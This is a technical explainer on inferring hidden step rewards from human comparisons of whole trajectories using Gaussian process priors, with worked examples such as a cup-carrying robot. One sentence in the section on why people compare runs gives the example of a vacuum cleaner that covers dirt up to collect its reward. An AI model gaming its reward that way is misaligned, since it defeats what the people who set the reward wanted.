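# Inferring reward functions from trajectory-level preference labels with Gaussian process priors

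## Trajectories, hidden rewards and Gaussian processes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent attempt a task twice and says which attempt was better, instead of giving numerical rewards. An algorithm then infers what the person values from many such answers. One family of methods does this with Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for reasoning about unknown functions. These methods estimate how much each action is worth in each situation and how uncertain each estimate is.

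### States, actions and rewards

A robot has to carry a full cup from the kitchen counter to a table. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as its position, its speed and how full the cup is. Its *action* might be to speed up, slow down or turn. The floor is slippery in places, so the same action in the same state can have different results, and transition probabilities give the chance of each. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.

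A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. When the robot follows a policy from start to finish it produces a *trajectory*, the complete record of states and actions

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}),$$

where $h$ is the number of steps. Because of the slippery floor, one policy can produce many different trajectories.

The reward function gives a number $r(s,a)$, the *step reward*, to each pair of state and action. Suppose that every step costs 0.1, a spill costs 5 and setting the cup down on the table earns 10. The *total return* of a trajectory is the sum

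$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} r(s_t, a_t).$$

A hurried run of 20 steps with one spill then has a total return of 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, and a careful run of 40 steps with no spill has 10 − 4 = 6. The best policy has the highest average total return. Given the transition probabilities and the step rewards, standard dynamic programming can compute it. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the sum above follows *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which counts every step equally over a fixed number of steps.

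In the preference setting, the values 0.1, 5 and 10 are all hidden. Someone who prefers the careful run may never have assigned a number to a spill. The step rewards are a modelling assumption: the person answers as if they had roughly added up such numbers for each run.

### Why people compare runs

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four problems with the obvious alternative, writing the reward function by hand. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task: a vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and it is hard to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death, should always be avoided, but the usual algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer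 has to choose an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when aims compete, someone has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others. For the cup robot, that means deciding how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one spill, which few people could do with confidence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward functions are hard to specify. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but this is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

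A rating, such as a mark out of ten, carries more information than a comparison. Wirth and colleagues agree, but doubt whether people can give the extra information reliably. They also cite experiments in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons worked better, and call for more tests with human subjects. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query.

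That evidence supports comparisons in general more than it supports comparing complete runs, because the contractors watched clips of one or two seconds. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time. Judging a whole run takes longer, and the label doesn't show which moment decided it. But the person sees how the run turned out, whereas two seconds of smooth walking look the same whether or not the cup later ends up on the floor.

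### What goes in and what comes out

The data consist of $N$ pairs of trajectories with one *preference label* each. In the coding that Novoseller and colleagues use, the label $y_i$ is +1/2 if the person prefers the second trajectory of pair $i$ and −1/2 if the person prefers the first, with no ties. The output is a probability distribution over reward functions. Bayes' rule gives it in outline:

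$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\, p(r).$$

Here $p(r)$ is the *prior*, the belief about the rewards before anyone has answered a question. $P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)$ is the probability of the observed answers if $r$ were the true reward function. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the updated belief.

A single best guess at the step rewards would hide how uncertain they are. If the kitchen floor is divided into 100 cells and the robot has three speeds, there are 300 unknown step rewards, and fifty comparisons supply at most fifty bits of information about them. Novoseller and colleagues note that each bit is relative to the pair compared and contains nothing explicit about the actions inside either run. If the robot spilled some coffee and also took a detour, the label doesn't show which of the two the person disliked. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*,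 and with few comparisons it has many plausible solutions. A posterior includes all of them, weighted by plausibility, and an algorithm can use the spread to decide which behaviour to try next or which pair to show.

To compute a posterior one needs a prior over reward functions and a rule connecting rewards to answers. The Gaussian process supplies the prior.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian distribution over several quantities has a mean for each quantity and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two tend to rise and fall together. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, define a Gaussian process (GP) as a possibly infinite family of random variables in which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the step rewards, one for each state-action pair $x$, which is described by coordinates such as position and speed. A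 mean function, usually set to zero, and a covariance function $k(x,x')$, called the *kernel*, completely specify the process.

The kernel carries the idea that similar situations have similar rewards. A common choice is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The *signal variance* $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of each reward, so it sets how large positive or negative rewards are likely to be. The *lengthscale* $\ell$ sets how far one has to move before the reward can change much. With a lengthscale of one floor cell, the rewards of neighbouring cells have a correlation of 0.61, and those of cells three apart have a correlation of 0.01. With a lengthscale of three cells, these correlations are 0.95 and 0.61. With a lengthscale of zero, all rewards are independent.

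Learning from data means conditioning this joint Gaussian on what has come in. In the textbook case somebody measures the function directly at $n$ points, with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$ on each measurement. Collect the measurements in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, the prior covariances among the measured points in a matrix $K$, and the covariances between those points and a new point $x_*$ in a vector $\mathbf{k}_*$. The belief about the function at $x_*$ is then Gaussian again, with

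$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus whatever the measurements have explained.

A single measurement illustrates both formulas. Suppose the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, the lengthscale is one cell, and the measured reward of some cell is 1. The posterior mean at that cell is then 0.91, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.09. In the next cell, the mean is 0.55 and the variance is 0.67. Three cells away, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is still almost 1.

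Rasmussen and Williams point out that the variance formula contains the measurement locations but not the measured values. One can therefore calculate, before making a measurement, how much it would reduce uncertainty. This holds for Gaussian models but not for every way of handling comparisons.

A badly chosen lengthscale distorts both the noise estimate and the predictions. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the data with other lengthscales and let the remaining parameters adjust. At a lengthscale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005. The fitted function bent sharply to match small differences between nearby points, and its uncertainty grew quickly away from the data. At 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. For the robot, if the lengthscale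 is too short, a comparison provides almost no information about cells that neither run visited. A lengthscale that is too long makes a wet patch lower the estimated reward of the dry floor around it. The squared exponential kernel also produces very smooth functions, which are a poor match for a reward that changes abruptly, as at the edge of a table.

Everything so far assumed that someone measures the function point by point, but here nobody measures the reward at each step. The person does not report total returns either. If they did, Gaussian conditioning could still handle them exactly, because each return is a sum of step rewards.

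### From returns to answers

The *link function* maps the difference in hidden total return between two trajectories, $\Delta = R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)$, to the probability that the person prefers $\tau_2$. Novoseller and colleagues require that this probability never fall as $\Delta$ grows, and that swapping the two trajectories change a probability $P$ to $1-P$. Equal returns therefore give a probability of 1/2.

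Four forms recur in the literature. The last two columns of the table give the probability for return differences of 1 and 3, where 3 is the gap between the careful and the hurried run with the cup. The slope $b$ is 0.1, and $c$ and $\sigma$ are both 1.

| Link | Probability of preferring $\tau_2$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1 if $\Delta>0$, 0 if $\Delta<0$ | 1 | 1 |
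| Linear | $\tfrac12 + b\Delta$, for $\Delta$ between $-\tfrac{1}{2b}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2b}$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Logistic | $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/c})$ | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Probit | $\Phi\left(\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\right)$ | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The noiseless link assumes that the person never errs, however close the two runs are in reward, so it gives zero probability to a single mistake or to two answers that contradict each other.

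With the linear link, the expected label is proportional to the difference in return. This makes the mathematics easy, and Novoseller and colleagues use the link for their proofs. But its probabilities stay between 0 and 1 only if all return differences lie within a fixed range.

The logistic link is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 method for scoring items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess's Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The constant $c$, called the temperature, sets how noisy the answers are.

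In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) derive the probit link by assuming that a person perceives the value of each option with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks the option that looks better. The difference between the two perceived values then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the person prefers option $A$ to option $B$ with probability $\Phi\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the options' true values and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

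The logistic and probit curves look much alike, and both approach certainty as the gap widens, but people's choices may not. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make some mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is. With that correction, the probability that the person picks the better run never exceeds 0.95.

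### How the two ideas came together

Chu and Ghahramani put a GP prior on a hidden worth function and learned it from statements that one item is better than another. Their items were single objects, each with its own features, so they did not have to divide credit among the parts of an item. Their probit link makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so they approximated it with a Gaussian.

Gaussian processes were first used in reward learning to learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's choices while performing a task. Levine, Koltun and Popović (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, modelled the reward as a GP over features of the state, with a kernel that learns which features matter. From human driving on a simulated highway, their method recovered a penalty for speeding near police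 cars that earlier methods did not capture accurately. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, used preferences as well. They treated each demonstrated action as preferred to the other actions available in that state, and adapted the probit likelihood of Chu and Ghahramani to the long-run value of each action. Their data still came from an expert's behaviour, and the preferences were between actions at a single state.

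In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues combined trajectory comparisons, hidden rewards and Gaussian processes (GPs). The agent generates both trajectories, a person compares them as wholes, and a GP prior over step rewards generalizes from the person's answer to similar states and actions. They tried two versions. One treats the labels as substitutes for the unobserved returns, and the other models the comparison through a link function.

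A year later, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, placed the GP on features of the whole trajectory, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. This avoids credit assignment, and a trajectory's reward need not be a sum over steps. But someone must choose the features, and the method yields no reward for individual steps.

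GP preference models are still used, often to tune a small number of settings. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses one to fit a walking aid to its wearer, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with numerical measurements. Other recent work, such as *UBP2* (2026), keeps the logistic link but replaces the GP with a parametric reward model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) puts a probability distribution over the parameters of such a model, so it can still choose questions based on the model's uncertainty.

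## How visit counts turn a trajectory into a weighted sum of rewards

The two runs with the cup had total returns of 3 and 6. We can compute these returns just by counting the steps of each kind. An ordinary step has a reward of −0.1, a step with a spill −5.1, and the step that sets the cup down 9.9. The hurried run has 18 ordinary steps, one spill and one delivery, so its return is −1.8 − 5.1 + 9.9 = 3. The careful run has 39 ordinary steps, no spill and one delivery, so its return is −3.9 + 9.9 = 6.

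The same bookkeeping works when every state-action pair is its own kind of step. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the vector of all step rewards, one entry per pair. The *visit counts* of a trajectory form a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of the same length, whose entry $z(x)$ records how often the trajectory visits pair $x$. Then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{h} r(x_t) = \sum_{x} z(x)\, r(x) = \mathbf{z}^{\top}\mathbf{r}.$$

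The first equality assumes that a person values a run as the sum of the values of its steps, and values a given step the same whenever it occurs. The other two equalities only regroup the terms. Novoseller and colleagues list additivity as the first assumption of their analysis, and recent applied work such as *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) still defines a trajectory's reward this way. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) calls the resulting account of people's choices the partial-return model and compares it with a competing model based on regret. Whether people judge runs by adding up steps is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests they don't.

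The dot product is a special case of the linear utility functions described in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). These functions score a trajectory by $\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}(\tau)$, where $\boldsymbol{\psi}(\tau)$ is a list of the trajectory's features and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds the unknown weights. If the features are visit counts, the weights are the step rewards.

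### What the counts keep and what they discard

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) derives the counts from a longer vector with one entry for every combination of state, action and time step. An entry is 1 if the agent took that action in that state at that time step, and 0 otherwise. This vector records the whole trajectory up to its last action. Because the reward of a state-action pair doesn't depend on the time step, each pair's entries can be summed over all time steps without changing the expected return. The sums show how often each pair occurred, but not when or in what order.

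Suppose every run has three steps, each of type A or B. There are eight possible sequences but only four possible count vectors. ABB, BAB and BBA all have one A and two B's, so the model gives them the same return whatever the rewards are. Someone who wants A to come first will always prefer ABB to BBA, but the model must assign each answer a probability of one half.

A good choice of state recovers some of the history. The cup robot's state includes how full the cup is, so a run with an early spill has more steps with a half-empty cup than a run with a late spill. Because their visit counts differ, the model can assign the two runs different values. Adding the time step to the state would restore the timing completely, but 300 state-action pairs over 40 steps would become 12,000 unknown rewards.

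*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) includes two baselines that differ in how they represent a trajectory. Each step has a vector of $d$ features. One baseline sums these vectors over the trajectory, so its input has $d$ numbers regardless of the trajectory's length. The other concatenates them, which keeps the full trace but takes $d$ numbers per step. With ten features and 500 steps, the first input has 10 numbers and the second has 5,000. The case for summing is strong when the only data are a few dozen one-bit answers.

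### A small example

The two kinds of step, A and B, are enough to work through most of the mathematics by hand. Let the horizon be 3 and the true rewards be $r_A = 1$ and $r_B = 0$. The first trajectory, AAA, has counts $\mathbf{z}_1 = (3,0)$ and a return of 3. The second, ABB, has counts $\mathbf{z}_2 = (1,2)$ and a return of 1.

Someone who knew both returns exactly could solve for the rewards: $3r_A = 3$ gives $r_A = 1$, and then $r_A + 2r_B = 1$ gives $r_B = 0$. Here the person only says which run was better. The difference in return is $R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) = 2r_A - 2r_B$, so the answer "the first" is evidence that A is worth more than B, but not of how much more. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) describes the loss of two kinds of information, the size of the rewards and their assignment to individual steps. Adding up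 the steps already hides the assignment, while the size is lost only when the person reduces the difference to a single bit.

### From a prior on steps to a prior on returns

A Gaussian process prior makes the step rewards jointly Gaussian. Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian too, so the prior on step rewards is automatically a prior on returns. Let $K$ be the matrix of prior covariances between step rewards, with entries $k(x,x')$. For two trajectories with counts $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$,

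$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(R(\tau), R(\tau')\big) = \sum_{x}\sum_{x'} z(x)\, z'(x')\, k(x,x') = \mathbf{z}^{\top}K\mathbf{z}'.$$

If the step rewards have prior mean zero, so do the returns.

The double sum pairs every step of the first run with every step of the second and adds up the kernel's similarity values for those pairs. In the example, AAA and ABB give nine pairs. Three match an A with an A, and six match an A with a B. If each reward has variance 1 and the two rewards are independent, only the matching pairs contribute, and the covariance is 3. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the other six pairs add 0.5 each and the covariance rises to 6. With a squared exponential kernel, this correlation means that A and B lie about 1.18 lengthscales apart.

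| Prior quantity | A and B independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $R(\tau_1)$ | 9 | 9 |
| Variance of $R(\tau_2)$ | 5 | 7 |
| Covariance of the two returns | 3 | 6 |
| Variance of $R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)$ | 8 | 4 |
| Covariance of $r_B$ with $R(\tau_1)$ | 0 | 1.5 |

The fourth row matters most for comparisons. Correlation makes the two returns vary together, which halves the prior variance of their difference. If A and B are probably worth about the same, the two runs probably are too, so the person is more likely to be choosing between runs of nearly equal value.

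The spread of returns also depends on trajectory length. The return over forty steps with unit-variance rewards has a standard deviation of about 6.3 if the rewards are independent and 40 if they are perfectly correlated. A signal variance that looks modest for single steps can therefore imply large differences in return between long trajectories, making most preference answers nearly certain under the prior. Placing the Gaussian process on features of the whole trajectory avoids this. The kernel in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* never gives a trajectory a prior variance above 1, however many steps it has.

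Statisticians use the same property outside reinforcement learning. *Gaussian Process Regression for Binned Data* (2018) infers children's height as a function of age from aggregated figures, using the fact that a Gaussian process and its integral are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Bandits with Aggregated Feedback* (2021) sketches a version in which each observation is an integral over a region. In both, as with trajectories, the data are totals and the goal is to infer the underlying function.

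### How information reaches steps nobody took

The last row of the table concerns B and a run that never visits it. In general, the prior covariance between the reward of a step $x$ and the return of a trajectory is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(r(x), R(\tau)\big) = \sum_{x'} k(x,x')\, z(x').$$

This is the summed similarity of $x$ to all the steps in the run, and it can be large even when $z(x) = 0$. If the rewards of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, an unexpectedly high return for AAA raises the estimates for both, whereas if they are independent, it raises only the estimate for A. In this example, the correlation moves the estimate for B in the wrong direction, because B's true reward is 0.

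Comparisons depend on the *difference* in return, so a reward's covariances with the two returns can partly or fully cancel. Suppose A and B are independent, and a third kind of step, C, appears in neither run but has a correlation of 0.5 with both A and B. The covariance of $r_C$ with each return is 1.5, so either return by itself would be informative about C. But its covariance with the difference is zero, so comparing these two runs gives no information about C, however many times the person does it.

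Without a kernel, we can't infer anything about steps that don't appear in the data. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) counts how often each state-action pair appears in preferred trajectories at each time step and subtracts how often it appears in rejected ones. Any pair that never appears goes into an "undecided" set.

How much sharing is useful depends on the task, and the experiments of Novoseller and colleagues use less of it than their description of the method suggests. In two of their three test problems, RiverSwim (6 states and 2 actions) and randomly generated problems (10 states and 5 actions), they set the lengthscale to zero and tried no other value. $K$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so two trajectories are similar only to the extent that they visit the same state-action pairs. The kernel shared information between pairs only in Mountain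 Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. For Gaussian process regression, they tried lengthscales from 1 to 3 for position and velocity and chose 2. They kept the action lengthscale at zero, so accelerating left in a state gave no prior information about accelerating right in the same state.

### Continuous states and discounting

Novoseller and colleagues cut Mountain Car's positions and velocities into ten intervals each, which with three actions makes 300 pairs to count. With continuous states, a trajectory practically never returns to exactly the same point, and a vector of counts would be infinitely long and almost entirely zero. But the covariance doesn't need the vector. It can run directly over the steps:

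$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(R(\tau), R(\tau')\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{h}\sum_{t'=1}^{h'} k(x_t, x'_{t'}).$$

On a finite set of pairs, this equals $\mathbf{z}^{\top}K\mathbf{z}'$ exactly. Computing it step by step takes 250,000 kernel evaluations for two runs of 500 steps, and about 1.3 billion for the covariances among the 100 runs behind fifty comparisons. A 300-pair grid needs only one matrix of 90,000 entries, which can be reused for all trajectories.

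Pavlovic and colleagues work in this continuous setting. They represent each step by the function $k(x,\cdot)$, each trajectory by the sum of these functions over its steps, and each comparison by the difference between two such sums. Dividing a trajectory's sum by its number of steps gives what *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes as a kernel mean embedding, a standard way to represent a probability distribution as a single function. The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two runs of $h$ steps, the prior variance of the difference in return is therefore $h^2$ times the squared discrepancy between the runs' steps. With a squared exponential kernel of non-zero lengthscale, this variance is zero only if both runs contain the same steps in the same proportions. So the kernel can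 distinguish any two runs of equal length unless they differ only in the order of their steps, which the counts don't record either.

Discounting changes only the weights. If a reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^{t-1}$ as much as one at the start, a visit at step $t$ adds $\gamma^{t-1}$ to the count instead of 1, and each term of the double sum is multiplied by $\gamma^{t-1}\gamma^{t'-1}$. This restores some information about timing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ABB has the counts (1, 1.71) and BBA has (0.81, 1.90), so their returns in the example are 1 and 0.81 instead of equal. But the timing information is very restricted, because one number fixes how much every delay matters. People who compare two finished runs may not discount at all. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* uses an undiscounted sum for the reward of a trajectory but includes a discount factor in the objective that the agent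 then maximizes.

### Expected counts for a policy

A policy has no fixed visit counts, since it can produce many different trajectories, but it does have expected ones. Let $\mathbf{d}_\pi$ be the average of $\mathbf{z}$ over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. These averages are the policy's *expected visitation frequencies*, and since the return is linear in the counts,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid \pi] = \mathbf{d}_\pi^{\top}\mathbf{r}.$$

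If a policy produces AAA three times out of four and ABB otherwise, its expected visitation frequencies are (2.5, 0.5), which don't match the counts of any single run, and its expected return is 2.5.

Computing $\mathbf{d}_\pi$ requires the transition probabilities or a sample of trajectories from the policy, but the visits in a finished run can be counted without either. Efroni and colleagues therefore estimate the rewards from observed counts, even though the theory of their problem is easier to state with expected ones. A poor transition model then can't distort the agent's reward estimates, but it can still lead the agent to choose the wrong policy, because the expected frequencies used for planning will be wrong.

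Two policies differ in expected return by $(\mathbf{d}_\pi - \mathbf{d}_{\pi'})^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) shows that under a Gaussian belief about the rewards, this difference is also Gaussian, with variance $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{v}$. Here $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{d}_\pi - \mathbf{d}_{\pi'}$ is the difference in visitation frequencies and $\Sigma$ is the current covariance of the rewards. In the paper's example, a robot collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. Two routes could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the entries of $\mathbf{v}$ for those two fruits are zero. The robot can therefore choose correctly without knowing how much the person likes cherries or pears, provided it learns enough about the apple and the corn.

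## Inferring step rewards when total returns are observed

Suppose we observe the total return of every run, perhaps with a small error. Each observation is then a sum of the hidden step rewards, weighted by visit counts, plus any error, and Gaussian conditioning gives the exact posterior. Novoseller and colleagues derive the solution for noisy returns, then replace the returns with preference labels.

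### The posterior from summed rewards

Stack the visit counts of $n$ trajectories as the rows of a matrix $Z$, with one column for each of the $d$ state-action pairs. The reported returns form a vector

$$\mathbf{R} = Z\mathbf{r} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where the errors in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance $s^2$. The prior gives the step rewards $\mathbf{r}$ a mean of zero and a covariance matrix $K$.

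In matrix form, the covariances derived earlier are $KZ^{\top}$ between rewards and returns and $ZKZ^{\top}$ among the returns. The independent errors only add $s^2$ to the variance of each return, so

$$\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{r}\\ \mathbf{R}\end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mathbf{0},\ \begin{bmatrix}K & KZ^{\top}\\ ZK & ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

To condition on the returns, split $\mathbf{r}$ into a part that $\mathbf{R}$ determines and a remainder. Let $W = KZ^{\top}(ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}$. The covariance between $\mathbf{r}-W\mathbf{R}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ is then $KZ^{\top} - W(ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I)$, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning $\mathbf{R}$ doesn't change the distribution of the remainder. Given the returns, the rewards are therefore the known vector $W\mathbf{R}$ plus a Gaussian remainder with mean zero:

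$$\text{mean} = KZ^{\top}(ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{R},$$

$$\text{covariance} = K - KZ^{\top}(ZKZ^{\top}+s^2I)^{-1}ZK.$$

If every trajectory had only one step, these would be the textbook formulas for measuring a function point by point.

The formula for the mean is easiest to read from right to left. $\mathbf{R}$ holds the reported returns. The inverse matrix turns them into one weight per trajectory, accounting for noise and for overlap between trajectories, so that two nearly identical trajectories don't count as independent evidence. $KZ^{\top}$ then spreads each trajectory's weight over the state-action pairs, giving a larger share to pairs that the trajectory visited more often or that are similar to those it visited.

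If the prior mean is not zero, one subtracts the returns it predicts from $\mathbf{R}$, applies the same formula to the differences, and adds the prior mean back to the result. A nonzero prior mean is useful when the designer already knows, for instance, that every step carries a small time penalty.

### A worked example

Take the two runs AAA and ABB again, with returns of 3 and 1 and true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. Let the prior rewards be independent with variance 1, so $K=I$, and let $s^2=1$. Then

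$$Z=\begin{bmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad ZZ^{\top}+I=\begin{bmatrix}10&3\\3&6\end{bmatrix},\qquad (ZZ^{\top}+I)^{-1}=\frac{1}{51}\begin{bmatrix}6&-3\\-3&10\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the inverse by the returns gives trajectory weights of 15/51 for AAA and 1/51 for ABB. Multiplying these weights by $Z^{\top}$ gives posterior mean rewards of $(3\cdot15+1)/51 = 46/51$ for A and $2/51$ for B, or about 0.90 and 0.04. The table also shows the posterior given each return alone, and given both returns with a prior correlation of 0.5 between the two rewards.

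| Returns observed | Mean of $r_A$ | Mean of $r_B$ | Variance of $r_A$ | Variance of $r_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AAA only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| ABB only | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Both, prior correlation 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The weight on ABB is small because the return predicted from AAA alone, 0.90, is already close to the actual return of 1. Adding ABB barely changes the estimates, but it reduces the variance of $r_B$ from 1 to 0.22. The estimate for A stays below its true value of 1 because the prior pulls it towards zero. With an error variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the estimates would be 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B.

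The two rewards also have a posterior covariance of −2/51, so if A is worth more than 0.90, B is probably worth less than 0.04. The covariance is negative because the return of ABB measures the sum $r_A + 2r_B$, so for a given return, a higher value for one reward implies a lower value for the other.

As with direct measurements, the covariance depends on which trajectories the agent ran and not on their returns. Returns of 30 and 10 would make both estimates ten times as large, but the variances would still be 0.10 and 0.22. So one can compare possible next runs in advance. For example, after AAA, a run of BBB would reduce the variance of $r_B$ to 0.10, compared with 0.22 for ABB. This assumes that $K$ and $s^2$ are fixed. Re-estimating the lengthscale or the noise from the returns would make the covariance depend indirectly on the returns.

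### What a sum already hides

Returns contain much more information than preference labels, including the size and overall level of the rewards, but they leave part of the credit assignment problem unsolved. In the row for ABB alone, the run returned 1, all of it from A, yet the estimate for B is twice the estimate for A. With a single total, only the number of times each step occurred distinguishes A from B, so this prior gives B twice the credit. Adding the run AAA resolves the ambiguity because it contains A without B.

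Such a run may not exist. Suppose the robot picks up the cup exactly once and puts it down exactly once in every run. The columns of $Z$ for these two steps are then identical, and the returns depend only on the sum of the two rewards. With independent unit-variance priors, the variance of their difference stays at 2 however many runs the robot completes. Even when the sum is known precisely, each reward has a variance of 0.5. A kernel can separate the two rewards if one of the steps resembles another step whose reward can be inferred from the data, but the separation then depends on the assumed similarity. The ambiguity is harmless unless the agent considers a policy that includes only one of the two steps.

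The same thing happens whenever there are fewer runs than unknown rewards. With 300 state-action pairs and fifty runs, at least 250 independent combinations of step rewards keep exactly their prior distribution, even if the returns are reported without error.

A total also doesn't show when the rewards occurred. Suppose A is worth 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and nothing at the third, while B is always worth nothing. AAA still returns 3 and ABB still returns 1, and a third run, BBA, returns 0. ABB and BBA have the same visit counts, so the formula treats their returns as two noisy measurements of one quantity. With $K=I$ and $s^2=1$, the estimates become 0.89 for A and −0.17 for B, which makes B look harmful because the model ignores timing.

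Adding the time step to the state would remove the error, and a kernel that makes rewards at nearby times similar would make the extra unknowns easier to estimate. The lengthscale for time controls this trade-off. At zero, rewards at different time steps are independent, and as the lengthscale grows, the model approaches the one that ignores timing.

### Computing cost

The formulas invert an $n\times n$ matrix, one row per trajectory, which takes time proportional to $n^3$. Building that matrix from $K$ takes on the order of $nd^2+n^2d$ operations, and storing $K$ takes $d^2$ numbers. An algebraically equivalent form inverts $d\times d$ matrices instead:

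$$\text{covariance} = \left(K^{-1}+\tfrac{1}{s^2}Z^{\top}Z\right)^{-1},\qquad \text{mean} = \text{covariance}\cdot\tfrac{1}{s^2}Z^{\top}\mathbf{R}.$$

This takes time proportional to $d^3$, and the number of runs affects only the quick step of computing $Z^{\top}Z$. Novoseller and colleagues use this form for their Bayesian linear regression, where $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and so is trivial to invert.

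Inverting the trajectory-sized matrix is faster when there are fewer trajectories than state-action pairs, and inverting the pair-sized matrix is faster when there are more. With the 300 pairs of the Mountain Car grid and 100 trajectories, the trajectory-sized inversion takes on the order of 1 million operations and the pair-sized inversion 27 million. With 3,000 trajectories, the trajectory-sized inversion takes on the order of 27 billion, while the pair-sized inversion still takes 27 million.

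When both numbers are large, or the states are continuous, the usual remedy is a sparse approximation. One chooses $m$ representative state-action pairs, called inducing points, and approximates every covariance by way of them:

$$K \approx K_{dm}K_{mm}^{-1}K_{md}.$$

Here $K_{mm}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points, $K_{dm}$ holds those between all pairs and the inducing points, and $K_{md}$ is its transpose. Each run then reduces to $m$ numbers, its summed similarities to the inducing points. The number of operations in the main computation falls to about $nm^2+m^3$, which is under 8 million for 3,000 runs and 50 inducing points.

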